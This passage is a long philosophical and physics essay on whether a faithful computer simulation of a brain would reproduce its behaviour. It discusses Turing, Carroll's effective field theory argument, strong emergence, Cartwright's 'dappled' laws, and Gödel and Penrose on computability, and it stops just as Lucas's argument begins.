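# Would an accurate physical simulation of a brain behave like the brain, or would that take new physics?

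## What the question is and what the argument says

A brain simulation is a computer process that calculates, step by step, how the physical state of a brain changes over time. Meteorologists simulate storms this way, and engineers simulate engines. A brain is also a physical object, so it seems that a computer with a good enough description of someone's brain should be able to work out what that person would do and say next. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, a prominent opponent of this idea, calls it a common scientific view in *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law* (2019). Some opponents hold that the brain depends on undiscovered physics, and others that no one could ever write down an adequate model of it. A third group accepts that the simulation would behave like the brain and denies only that it would have a mind.

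"Behaviour" here means the signals a brain sends to muscles and glands, given the signals it receives from the senses and the rest of the body. A simulation behaves like the brain if, for the same inputs, its outputs follow the same probability distribution. Suppose a man in a certain state would ask for tea seven times in ten and coffee the other three. A simulation of his brain matches him if it has the same odds, even if one morning he asks for tea and the simulation asks for coffee.

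### Turing's broadcast and Dreyfus's version

The mathematician Alan Turing put the argument to a general audience in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk from May 1951. He began from what he called the universality of digital computers. A digital computer can replace any other calculating machine, meaning a device that takes in data and later prints an answer, though it can't replace a machine such as a bulldozer. The programmer makes the computer calculate what the other machine would print in given circumstances, and then print that. Turing concluded that if brains are a sort of machine, "our digital computer suitably programmed, will behave like a brain".

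Turing granted that people could reasonably challenge several of his assumptions. He assumed that the computer would have enough speed and storage, and guessed that it would need to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer of the day. He also assumed that the brain's behaviour could be predicted by calculation, at least in principle. He mentioned the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington's argument that quantum indeterminacy makes such a prediction impossible even in theory. Eddington's work had influenced Turing in his youth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*.

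Turing did not reply directly, but later in the talk, while discussing free will, he suggested that a machine could take a random element from a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. This partly answers Eddington. If quantum events make the brain's outputs partly random, no calculation will predict the next one, but a machine that makes its own random draws with the right probabilities still has the same behaviour in the sense above. A full answer also requires calculating those probabilities.

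Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and severe critic of artificial intelligence research, described a version of the argument in 1972 with a weaker conclusion than Turing's. If the nervous system obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, as we have every reason to suppose, then "some physical device" ought to be able to reproduce its behaviour. That device could be a second brain grown in a laboratory. To conclude that a digital computer could do it, one must also assume that computers can calculate what the laws imply. The blog Conscious Entities (2014) reports a version from a writer named O'Brien, which explicitly assumes that the world consists of physical processes and that a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired precision. But O'Brien's conclusion is about consciousness, and the two assumptions do not obviously support it.

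### The four premises

Restricted to behaviour, the argument runs as follows.

1. The brain's physical processes fix its behaviour.
2. Those processes follow known physical laws.
3. Those laws are computable.
4. A sufficiently faithful model of the brain, with a description of its starting state, could exist.

Therefore a computer that ran this model from this starting state would behave as the brain does.

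*Is Mental Process Non-Computable?* presents much the same reasoning as mainstream scientific thought, provided one ignores every practical limit on the computer.

In premise 1, to "fix" behaviour means to determine at least the probability of each output. The known laws in premise 2 are those of the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with gravity in weak fields. Physics is known to be incomplete. Penrose (1990), summarising his book *The Emperor's New Mind*, lists gaps that include the masses of the fundamental particles, the cores of black holes and the origin of the universe. Premise 2 requires only that physicists know the laws for matter under the conditions inside a skull. "New physics" will mean a departure from the Core Theory under those conditions.

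New physics alone would not defeat the argument. Suppose physicists discovered an unknown force acting in neurons and found an ordinary computable equation for it. Premise 2 would be false, but programmers could add the equation to the model and the conclusion would still hold. An opponent who appeals to undiscovered laws must therefore also claim that a computer could not calculate their effects, or that nobody could build them into a model.

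### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is the idealised computer that Turing defined in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that sits over one square at a time, and a finite set of internal states. In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, Copeland lists its six basic operations: move the tape one square left, move it one square right, read a symbol, replace a symbol, change state, and halt. A finite table of instructions determines which operation comes next. The machine has unlimited tape and time. Turing showed that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other Turing machine if it starts with a description of that machine on its tape. Ordinary computers are universal machines with limited memory, so a faster computer finishes sooner but can't solve new kinds of problem.

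Something is computable if a Turing machine could calculate it, step by step, to any chosen precision. π is computable even though its digits never end, because a short program can produce as many of them as anyone wants. A physical law is computable in this sense if a machine given a precise enough description of a system can calculate the system's later state, or the probabilities of its possible later states, to any chosen precision.

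The halting problem is the standard example of something that is not computable. Suppose all Turing machines are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let H(x, y) be 1 if machine x eventually halts when it starts with the number y on its tape, and 0 if it runs for ever. Every value of H is definite, yet no Turing machine can calculate them all. If one could, a programmer could use it to make a machine D that, given a number x, works out H(x, x), then loops for ever if the value is 1 and halts if it is 0. D is also a Turing machine, so it has a number, d. Suppose D starts with d on its tape. If it halts, H(d, d) is 1, so D must loop. If it loops, H(d, d) is 0, so D must halt. Both cases are contradictory, so no Turing machine can calculate H.

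The distinction that matters for the brain is between a definite rule and a computable one. Penrose relies on it when he objects that "well-defined mathematical" does not by itself imply "computable". In *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008) argue that determinism does not imply computability either, since a mathematical scheme might fix the entire history of the universe and still not be computable. They nevertheless describe all known physical laws as computable.

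Premise 3 is thus a claim about nature, and no theorem of Turing's proves it. Copeland criticizes philosophers on both sides, among them John Searle and Paul and Patricia Churchland, for trying to derive it from the Church–Turing thesis. According to that thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything a human clerk can calculate by following exact rules with pencil and paper, without ingenuity. It implies nothing about neurons, which need not work like clerks. The physical Church–Turing thesis, that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system, would support premise 3, but the evidence for that thesis has to come from physics.

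### Three facts of quantum theory

Quantum theory describes the atoms and molecules that make up neurons. Physicists represent a system by its quantum state, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible result of a measurement. For instance, measuring an electron's spin along a chosen direction always gives either "up" or "down". Before the measurement, the spin's state consists of two amplitudes, *a* for up and *b* for down, and both can be nonzero.

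While nobody measures the system and nothing else disturbs it, the state changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation,

iħ dψ/dt = Hψ,

where ψ is the state, ħ is a constant of nature and H (no relation of the halting function) represents the system's energy. Chance plays no part in this change. The state now and the equation together fix the state later.

When the experimenter measures the state, the result is up with probability |*a*|² or down with probability |*b*|², and the state then becomes the one that matches the result. This change to a single definite outcome is called collapse. Standard quantum theory gives these probabilities but doesn't determine which result a particular measurement will have. Penrose calls the smooth change U and the collapse R.

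Collapse as the standard theory describes it is compatible with the conclusion, because a simulation can imitate a random event with a random draw. Penrose, however, thinks that collapse is a physical process connected with gravity, and that the right theory of it, which physicists do not yet have, will turn out to be non-computable. If he is right, random draws would be a poor substitute for what happens in a brain.

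### A simulated person in pain

Imagine that a woman burns her hand, and that a computer runs an accurate simulation of her brain, including the nerve signals from the burn. Someone asks the simulated woman whether she is in pain. People often treat three separate questions about this case as one: whether she would give the same answers as the real woman, whether she would feel anything, and whether anyone could build such a simulation.

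If the four premises are true, the simulation outputs "yes, it's agony" as often as the woman would say it, and sends the same commands to wince. The premises don't cover what pain is like.

Whether the simulated woman feels anything is a separate question because, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth writes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, consciousness is not primarily about what a system does. Searle (1995), in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, accepts that computers can simulate brain processes but adds that a simulated explosion is not an explosion. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) similarly argues that no amount of added detail will turn a simulated storm into a real one. New physics would not obviously settle the question either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, asks why, if it feels like nothing to be a Turing machine, it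 should feel like something to be a Turing machine that can also solve the halting problem. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he again says that even if the brain had powers beyond a Turing machine's, he cannot see how they would explain experience. So discovering non-computable physics in neurons would change our prediction of what the simulated woman says, but would do little to settle whether she feels anything.

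Turing compared the programmer who would build her to a man on a desert island who has to write a treatise on family life on Mars. The man has too little paper, and would not know what to write if he had more. An engineer can agree with this and still accept premise 4, which requires only that an adequate model could exist. Someone who thinks no such model is possible even in principle rejects the premise.

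### Who denies which premise

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose sorted opinions about consciousness and computation into four positions, lettered A to D. The table below paraphrases them, and its last column relates each position to the premises above.

| Position | Claim | Same behaviour? | Would the simulation have a mind? | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Thinking is computation, and the right computation brings awareness with it | Yes | Yes | None |
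| B | A computer could simulate the brain's action, but would not be aware by doing so | Yes | No | None |
| C | The brain's physical action produces awareness, but no computer can even simulate that action | No | No | 2, and 3 for the true laws |
| D | Science cannot explain awareness in any terms | Depends on whether the mind moves the body | Left open | 1, if it does |

Position A is what Searle calls "strong AI", and B is Searle's own view. Penrose holds C, but he doesn't apply it to everything the brain does: "A lot of what the brain does you could do on a computer," he says in Edge's *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*. He makes an exception for conscious understanding, based on an argument from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof. He accepts premise 1, since he thinks that mental states depend on the same laws as inanimate objects. A believer in D may well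 reject premise 1, because if a soul outside physics influences the neurons, physical processes alone do not determine what the body does. If the soul has no effect on them, physical processes may still determine the body's behavior, and the simulation could behave correctly without a soul.

Aaronson doubts that C is a stable position. He points out that one could, in principle, list every reply a person would make to every question anyone could ask in a million years. The list would be long but finite, so a computer could answer from it. By Aaronson's account, Penrose concedes this but replies that such a table is not a "proper" simulation, because nothing about it gives us reason to believe that its statements are true. Aaronson thinks Penrose has then moved from C to B, because he is rejecting a machine for its inner workings even though its answers are right. The objection counts against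 C as a claim about conversations of limited length, but not against the narrower claim that no calculation from the laws of physics would generate those replies. Premises 2 and 3 are about calculations of that kind.

Some people accept that the brain obeys known and even computable laws, but deny premise 4 because they think the brain is too complex, or too closely coupled to its surroundings, for any model to capture. Penrose's scheme has no letter for this view.

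The physicist Sean Carroll has defended a dilemma for anyone who denies premise 2. If a theory of mind leaves the known physical laws of the brain unchanged, it gives no reason to expect a brain that obeys those laws to behave differently. If it changes them, its supporters must say which law changes and how.

In a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, the computer scientist John McCarthy had no objection to new physics but saw no need of it for artificial intelligence. Penrose admits that most philosophers, physicists and neuroscientists also think we already know all the relevant physics. He chooses instead to change the laws, and says the change must come in the collapse of the quantum state. In 1990 he could not offer the new law.

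## The case that a faithful simulation would behave like the brain

Materialists tend to accept that a good enough simulation would behave like the brain, but so do some philosophers who think there is more to consciousness than physics. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness and still defends what he calls the emulation argument. To emulate a brain, in his sense, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument belongs to a longer case that machines will one day far exceed human intelligence, so its conclusion is about artificial intelligence (AI) of at least human level. It has three premises:

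- (i) The brain is a machine.
- (ii) People will be able to emulate that machine before long.
- (iii) An emulation of it would be an AI.

A machine here is any complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be one, and Chalmers sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. The claim that the brain is a machine is weaker than premise 2 of the simulation argument, because the laws could be ones that nobody has discovered.

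He supports (ii) by arguing that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating a machine's microphysics closely enough amounts to emulating the machine. He adds that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries, barring a disaster or deliberate ban. The timing doesn't matter here, but the claim about microphysical processes does, because it presupposes that the laws are computable, which is premise 3.

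Chalmers makes (iii) true almost by definition, because he uses "intelligence" to mean the capacity to produce certain physical outputs. He can therefore set aside John Searle and Ned Block's objection that an emulation might produce the right outputs without having a mind.

His answer to Penrose and Dreyfus is less useful here. He points out that his argument does not require the AI to be a computer. If the brain exploits some quantum process that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers could build a device that exploits the same process. His conclusion about AI would then still hold, but the device would be more like a second brain grown in a laboratory and would not be a simulation.

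Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that something non-physical helps drive the neurons. He finds little evidence for this and doubts it would help his opponents much, because even if consciousness helps cause behaviour, there is little reason to think a machine couldn't reproduce its role. But he does not consider the matter settled. His evidence that the brain is mechanical is general, and a sceptic could fairly ask how anyone knows that no unfamiliar influence acts on the atoms in a neuron.

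### Carroll's dilemma

Sean Carroll gives the most detailed answer in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021). He notes that the human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 700 trillion connections between them, and that nobody understands very well how it works, but that physicists do understand the particles inside it. Given a complete description of those particles' quantum state, the Core Theory provides an equation for how the state will change and probabilities for the results of any collapse. It therefore makes a definite prediction for any brain, however complicated. Carroll argues that a theory of mind must either accept that prediction or reject it.

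On several theories of mind, a faithful simulation would behave like the brain. The philosopher Philip Goff, replying to Carroll in *Putting Consciousness First*, describes a version of panpsychism in which mass and charge are forms of consciousness. He says physics describes what these properties do but not what they are, much as someone can play chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. William Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, argues against Carroll that the cosmos as a whole could have mental properties without any change in the known laws.

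Either view could be true and the simulation would still behave like the brain. Carroll argues that if a physical state P always leads to a mental state M, and M always leads to a behaviour B, then P always leads to B, so someone who knows P can work out B without mentioning M. He also uses the imaginary creatures that philosophers call zombies to argue that such theories fail to explain consciousness, but the simulation argument doesn't depend on that.

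The other option is to reject the Core Theory's prediction. How hard that is to defend depends on how strong the evidence is that the theory applies in the brain.

### Effective field theory

*The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021) sets out the evidence, which comes partly from experiments and partly from the kind of theory the Core Theory is.

A field has a value at every point of space, as temperature has a value at every point in a room. In quantum field theory, each type of particle is an excitation of its own field, so an electron is a small disturbance in the electron field. Physicists use an *effective* field theory only for interactions below a stated energy, called the cutoff and written Λ. They measure these energies in electron volts (eV). One eV is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a potential difference of one volt.

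It may seem odd that a theory could be reliable below the cutoff when nobody knows what happens above it. The physicist Kenneth Wilson explained why in the early 1970s. High energies go with short wavelengths, and unknown short-wavelength processes do influence slower, larger ones. But their influence amounts to an adjustment of quantities such as mass and charge, which physicists measure anyway, together with an endless series of extra terms that become tiny at low energies. For the potential energy of a single field φ the series is

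V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

where m is the mass of the field's particle and the c's are plain numbers. At an energy E, each step beyond φ⁴ brings in another factor of about E/Λ. Chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10² eV, and 10¹¹ eV is a safe value for the Core Theory's cutoff. The φ⁵ term is then smaller by a factor of a billion and the φ⁶ term by a billion billion. This reasoning assumes that the c's are not enormous. Carroll calls that an expectation rather than a theorem, though it holds in the models where physicists can calculate the c's, and experiments also limit them.

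Newton's theory of gravity did not specify where it would stop working. Before the relevant tests, it might have failed for strong or very weak gravity, fast objects, or antimatter. It turned out to fail for strong gravity, as Mercury's orbit shows. An effective field theory specifies where it should work, in terms of the energy that particles exchange when they interact. So if it succeeds at a given energy in one setting, physicists have reason to trust it at that energy in untested settings. The Core Theory has one further condition, that gravity be weak, which in practice excludes little besides black holes and the very early universe.

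The 10¹¹ eV figure comes from particle accelerators. The Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together at about 10¹³ eV, but each proton's energy is shared among many constituents, and Carroll takes 10¹¹ eV as the energy up to which experimenters have thoroughly explored individual collisions. By comparison, it takes 13.6 eV to pull the electron out of a hydrogen atom and 3.6 eV to break a bond between two carbon atoms. A proton in a speeding bullet has about 0.01 eV of kinetic energy. If the framework is right but the Core Theory fails in organisms, physicists have overestimated the energy up to which the theory holds by a factor of more than a billion.

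The physicist Steven Weinberg argued that any deeper theory that describes particles at low energies will look like a quantum field theory at those energies, provided that it obeys quantum mechanics and relativity and that widely separated experiments do not affect each other. He called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously. If it holds, the equations for a neuron's atoms would be the same even if space consisted of discrete units or particles consisted of tiny strings.

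### Unknown particles and forces

Physicists expect to find more particles, and dark matter is a strong hint that some exist. Premise 2 depends on whether an undiscovered particle could affect a neuron.

Suppose an unknown particle, X, pushes on the electrons in neurons by exchanging another particle, Y, with them. Physicists draw this as a diagram in which an electron and an X come in from the left, exchange a Y, and leave on the right. Crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory, means that the same diagram rotated ninety degrees also describes a possible process. In the rotated diagram, an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, annihilate into a Y, which then becomes an X and an anti-X. The strengths of the two processes are related, so a particle that pushed on electrons in the brain should also appear when physicists collide electrons with positrons at high enough energy.

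Such an X would have no electric charge, or physicists would have noticed it long ago. It would leave no track in a detector, but physicists can still detect it indirectly. The Large Electron–Positron Collider at CERN measured how quickly the Z boson, a heavy and very short-lived particle, decays. Each extra type of particle the Z can decay into would shorten its life and so widen the spread of its measured energies. Physicists express the result as a number of neutrino types, which was 2.9840 ± 0.0082; three types are known. According to Carroll, this rules out any unknown particle lighter than half the mass of the Z, or about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV, that interacts with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do.

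That limit is very strict, because neutrinos hardly interact with matter. About 10²¹ of them pass through a person's body in a lifetime, and roughly one will interact with an atom. A particle that played any part in thinking would have to interact far more often.

Present accelerators might be unable to produce a particle heavier than about 10¹¹ eV. But if such particles were common, their gravity would be detectable, so their total mass in the Solar System cannot exceed that of the dark matter there. This limits particles of 10¹¹ eV to about three per litre, or around four in a whole human brain at any moment. The limit is lower for heavier particles.

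The remaining possibility is a field whose particles interact too feebly for anyone to detect them singly, but which add up to a force, as happens with gravity. Experimenters search for a "fifth force" of this type by measuring the forces between objects of different chemical composition. The limits depend on the range of the force:

| Range of the force | Greatest strength the experiments allow |
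|---|---|
| 1 millimetre or more | Less than a thousandth of gravity |
| More than 0.1 millimetres | Weaker than gravity |
| 1 micrometre | About 10⁹ times gravity, which is 10⁻²⁷ of electromagnetism |
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the size of an atom | Less than 10⁻⁶ of electromagnetism |

Most human cells are between 10 and 100 micrometres across, so a new force reaching from one neuron to another would be negligible next to the electrical forces already there. The limit on the strength of a new force is loosest at the size of an atom. Even there, a force a millionth as strong as electromagnetism would change the energy of a chemical bond by a few millionths of an electron volt (eV). The random motion of molecules at body temperature involves about 0.03 eV, some ten thousand times as much. Such a force would change the speed of a reaction less than warming the brain by a hundredth of a degree would.

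### What a changed law would have to specify

These limits all assume that effective field theory is the right framework, but someone who thinks the mind alters physics can reject that assumption. Carroll considers several ways to reject it and asks what each would require.

One proposal is that particles have mental states in addition to their physical ones. Suppose that each electron could be happy or sad, whatever its spin and position. Physicists predict how electrons scatter off each other by adding up contributions from every state an electron can have. Doubling the number of states would change the predicted rates, which would then clearly disagree with experiment. If all electrons were happy all the time, the rates would stay the same, but happiness would have no effect on anything. Anyone defending the proposal would have to explain why mental states don't count in this sum even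 though they influence the electrons.

A second way is to alter the smooth evolution that the Schrödinger equation describes. The speed of the chemical reactions in a neuron depends on the masses of its particles, mₙ, and their charges, qₙ. These could vary with the situation S:

mₙ → mₙ(S), qₙ → qₙ(S).

For example, electrons might be slightly heavier in a conscious brain, and S might measure how well the brain integrates information. The theorist would have to define S and say how it changes over time. A particle also gains energy when its mass increases, so either energy is not conserved or it came from somewhere. A "mental sector" might supply it, but then the theorist would need laws for that sector too.

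The third way is to alter collapse. The standard rule for its probabilities, |ψₐ|² for an outcome *a* with amplitude ψₐ, is called the Born rule. Carroll writes the altered rule as

p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ),

where Mₐ is some mental property connected with the outcome. Imagine a molecule in a neuron that has an even chance, by the Born rule, of changing shape and setting off a signal. With the altered rule, the person's intention to move a hand might raise the chance to six in ten. A physicist who tested the Born rule on equipment with no mind would find nothing unusual.

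Quantum randomness doesn't leave room for the mind to act without breaking a physical law, though this idea appeals to people who think it does. If intentions regularly raised an outcome's probability from five in ten to six in ten, the Born rule would be false. Carroll calls this change "a wild modification of conventional physics". Its supporters would have to say what Mₐ is, what law governs it, and what the function *f* is, and *f* would have to give probabilities that add up to one.

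Any of these changes would make premise 2 false, but a programmer could still add the new equations to the model if they were computable.

### Strong emergence

Goff denies that he has to change the Core Theory to give the mind new powers, and appeals instead to strong emergence. Temperature is a *weakly* emergent property, because someone who knew what all the molecules in a gas were doing could in principle work out its temperature. Nobody could derive a *strongly* emergent property or power from the parts and their laws, even in principle.

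In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff imagines a superintelligence that knows everything about the particles and fields in his brain at one moment and uses the Core Theory to predict where the particles will be at the next. If strong emergence is real, some of these predictions will be false. On his view, the Core Theory would still not need correcting, because it is a complete theory of what particles and fields can do by themselves. A conscious brain is a further thing with its own powers, and the brain and its particles together determine what happens. Goff would describe this as a new biological theory coming into play, and he says neurobiology is the place to look for it.

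Carroll argues in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* that strong emergence cannot add new behaviour without violating the Core Theory, because the theory is local. Under the theory, an electron responds only to the other fields at the point where it is, so the brain as a whole cannot affect it in any other way. He made the same point earlier in *Consciousness and Downward Causation*, saying that as long as the fields at that point are the same, it makes no difference whether the electron is in a nail, a brain or interstellar space.

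Carroll's argument is stronger. Goff can reserve the word "modify" for changes to the powers of single particles, but he concedes that the Core Theory would wrongly predict where the particles go. A simulation that used only the Core Theory would make the same error. Strong emergence is therefore new physics in the sense that matters for premise 2.

That does not make it impossible. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, work out what a law with strong emergence could look like. In simplified form, the next state of a particle is

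next state = (its own motion) + (effects of its neighbours) + σ × (effects of the whole).

The first two terms are ordinary physics. The "filter function" σ depends on the arrangement of all the particles. It is zero when a few particles meet in an accelerator and becomes nonzero when atoms form something like a brain. In one version, the effects of the whole depend only on the physical state of the particles. Another version adds new large-scale variables that the particles do not determine. The paper calls this augmented emergence and describes it as close to what philosophers mean by strong emergence.

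If σ and the extra effects depend only on the particles, a programmer who knew the rule could add it to the simulation and start from the same physical description as before. With augmented emergence, two brains that matched atom for atom could still behave differently because their extra variables had different values. The simulation's starting state would have to include those values, and it isn't clear how anyone would measure them.

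Carroll and Parola call such laws a logical possibility but say that current physics gives no reason to believe in them. A full theory would also have to avoid runaway instabilities and respect conservation laws, or break them only by amounts too small to have been noticed. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) goes further and says that using strong emergence to explain consciousness falls outside the scientific method. This seems too harsh, because Goff expects strong emergence to show up as brain functions that the underlying electrochemistry does not explain, and Carroll agrees that experiments could test for it.

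Goff's positive case is mostly an appeal to ignorance, and he is fairly open about this. He once accepted the argument that if the brain had strongly emergent powers, scientists would probably have found them by now, but conversations with neuroscientists changed his mind. He notes that a single pixel in a typical brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons, and that researchers know little about how cells carry out the brain's large-scale functions. This is a fair answer to anyone who argues from the record of neuroscience, but a weaker one to Carroll, whose evidence concerns electrons and nuclei and doesn't depend on brain research.

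### From colliders to brains

But results from colliders may not apply to brains. A brain contains about 10²⁷ particles, and collider experiments typically study only a few at a time, so they would not reveal a law that applied only to large, complex arrangements.

Carroll answers that the particles in a brain are sparse by the standards of particle physics. He measures length in units of the electron's Compton wavelength, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres, which is a natural length in the quantum theory of electrons. A brain's volume of 1,260 cubic centimetres contains about 10³² cubes with sides of that length, so there is less than one particle for every 100,000 cubes. Almost all the rest of the brain is much too far from any given electron to affect it significantly. Nothing in the physics suggests that the equations should fail in such conditions.

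The calculation shows no physical reason to expect a breakdown, but it can't exclude one because it relies on locality, which the opponent doubts. Carroll admits that existing data don't necessarily rule out laws that apply only to complex collections of particles. He considers such laws a profound departure from everything else physicists know, and as far as he knows, nobody has carefully investigated forces of this kind. The case for premise 2 is therefore stronger against a new particle or an ordinary force, which experimenters have looked for, than against a law specific to brains.

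A related doubt is whether small things determine what large things do. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) traces our confidence that they do to everyday experience of large objects made of smaller ones, such as cloth made of threads, and warns that this intuition may fail at scales far below the atom. The simulation argument doesn't depend on what happens at those scales, because it requires only that electrons, nuclei and electromagnetic fields determine what neurons do. The paper also mentions an argument that reduction already fails in chemistry, which, if correct, would threaten the simulation argument more directly.

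The philosopher Nancy Cartwright raises the most general version of the worry. She thinks the world is "dappled", with different laws holding in different parts of it. *Heterogeneity according to Cartwright* (2014) quotes her view that the successes of physics may be evidence that its theories are true, but not that they are universal. She argues that even the best law holds only so long as nothing happens that the theory cannot describe. When physicists test a law, they work hard to keep out any influence they do not know how to model, so the test shows that the law holds when such influences are absent.

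Cartwright's *Where do laws of nature come from?* ties laws to "nomological machines". A nomological machine is a stable arrangement of parts that produces regular behaviour when it runs repeatedly in a suitably stable environment. A collider, with its shielding and vacuum pipes, fits this description very well. A living brain fits it less obviously, because it changes constantly and is open to its surroundings. On Cartwright's view, the Core Theory could be true in the collider and yet not apply to some of what goes on in a neuron.

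Other philosophers, including Hoefer in *For Fundamentalism*, have defended universal laws against her. *Fundamental Laws and the Completeness of Physics* also rejects her analysis, but acknowledges that the analysis would seriously damage the claim that physics is complete if it could be defended. Carroll doesn't discuss Cartwright in his two 2021 papers, but his comparison with Newton's gravity applies to her argument. Her caution is appropriate for Newton's theory, which gave no indication of where it would fail, but an effective field theory does indicate where it would fail, and the brain is well within that limit.

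Cartwright could respond that the limit is itself part of the theory and depends on the assumption that everything that acts on an electron is a field. She would be right, so physics alone cannot refute her. But the influence her argument allows for would have to move electrons in neurons, be neither a field nor a force, and have left no trace in any experiment so far. Her argument gives no reason to think that brains contain such an influence. Until someone finds one, it is reasonable to treat premise 2 as very probably true.

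### Known laws and computable laws

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws underlying the whole of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were "much too complicated to be soluble" (quoted in *Reduction to the Fundamental*). That difficulty is practical, and faster computers have reduced it. Faster computers would not help if the laws were non-computable, but under premise 3, the laws are computable.

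Carroll's case does not establish premise 3. He argues that the Core Theory fixes how a brain's quantum state will change, but a rule can be definite without being computable. The equation he has in mind adds up contributions from infinitely many possible configurations of the fields. Physicists can approximate this sum well enough to test the theory on a few particles, but that does not show that a step-by-step procedure exists for 10²⁷ of them, with a guaranteed limit on the error. Chalmers assumes there is one when he says that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and the physicist David Deutsch has proposed something similar as a basic principle of physics. Penrose can accept nearly all of Carroll's evidence about particles and forces and still deny that a computer can simulate these processes so closely.

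## The case that human understanding cannot be computed

Penrose argues from mathematical logic that no computer could simulate a brain. In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, Penrose (1996) recalls that he once held a view close to strong AI. He gave it up after a logic course at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953, where he learned about Turing machines and a theorem that Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931. As he understood it, the theorem shows that human reason can always go beyond any fixed system of rules that it can trust. If that is right, and if reasoning is something the brain does, the brain does something that no computer can.

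### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. A computer can check any proof in such a system line by line. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it always proves one or the other. In the early twentieth century, David Hilbert and other mathematicians hoped for systems with both properties. Gödel showed that no consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic is complete. His proof constructs a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system".

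Call the system F. Gödel gave a number to every statement and every proof in F. "This is a proof of that statement" then becomes a claim about two numbers, which arithmetic can express. To make a statement refer to itself, he used incomplete statements such as "number __ is even". To *diagonalise* an incomplete statement is to fill its blank with its own number. Now take this one:

Diagonalising statement number __ gives a statement with no proof in F.

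Suppose its number is d. Diagonalising it gives:

Diagonalising statement number d gives a statement with no proof in F.

Call this second statement G. Diagonalising statement number d gives G itself, so G is true exactly when F contains no proof of G.

Suppose F did contain a proof of G. F is strong enough to check its own proofs, so it would also prove that G has a proof. But that is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and since this is just what G states, G is true. (On a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, F doesn't prove the negation of G either.)

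The reasoning shows that G is true only by assuming that F is consistent, and most of the dispute about minds is about this assumption. F can prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove G, which no consistent F can do. So a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem. A stronger system may be able to prove that F is consistent. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes a sequence of such systems. Second-order arithmetic proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, third-order arithmetic proves the same of second-order arithmetic, and so on without end.

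Penrose mostly uses an equivalent result about computers. Suppose a procedure A takes two numbers, q and n, and is *sound*, meaning that it halts only if Turing machine q would run for ever on input n. A need not halt in every such case. When both inputs are the same number n, what A does depends only on n, so some Turing machine, say number k, does the same thing when given n. Machine k therefore does on input k what A does on (k, k). If A halted on (k, k), machine k would halt on k, but because A is sound, machine k would also have to run for ever on k. This is a contradiction, so neither halts. Anyone who knows that A is sound can therefore know that machine k never halts on k, which A cannot establish. Penrose uses "P-sentence" for a claim that a particular Turing machine computation never halts. G is equivalent to a P-sentence, since it amounts to the claim that a machine searching for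 a proof of G in F would never find one.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a careful conclusion about minds in a 1951 lecture. Koellner, a philosopher at Harvard, restates it with three sets of statements. T contains all the truths of arithmetic. K contains everything an idealised human mind could prove with unlimited time and memory. F contains everything a particular machine can prove. Suppose some machine matches the idealised mind, so that F = K. The idealised mind proves only truths, by assumption, so F is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. But that sentence is not in F, so the idealised mind can't prove it either.

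So, in Gödel's words, either the mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems". Both could be true. Diophantine problems are questions about whole-number solutions to equations, and an absolutely unsolvable one has a true answer that the mind could never prove.

Gödel believed the first alternative but did not think he could prove it. He allowed that a finite rule might produce everything humans can prove, but said that we could then never know with mathematical certainty that all its results were correct. He also thought that if the first alternative were true, the mind would be separate from the brain, because the brain appears to be a finite machine. In effect, he would have rejected premise 1 of the simulation argument. Penrose instead places the mind in the brain but rejects the idea that a computer can simulate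 what the brain does.

The logician George Boolos had a reservation about the disjunction. He wrote that it is "certainly not obvious" what it means to say that a human mind is a Turing machine, and Feferman (1995) quotes him with approval in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*. The theorem is about what a machine can print, so to apply it to people, one must first specify which of the things they say and write count as output.

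### Lucas's argument

The philosopher John Lucas tried to establish the first alternative outright. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons roughly as follows.

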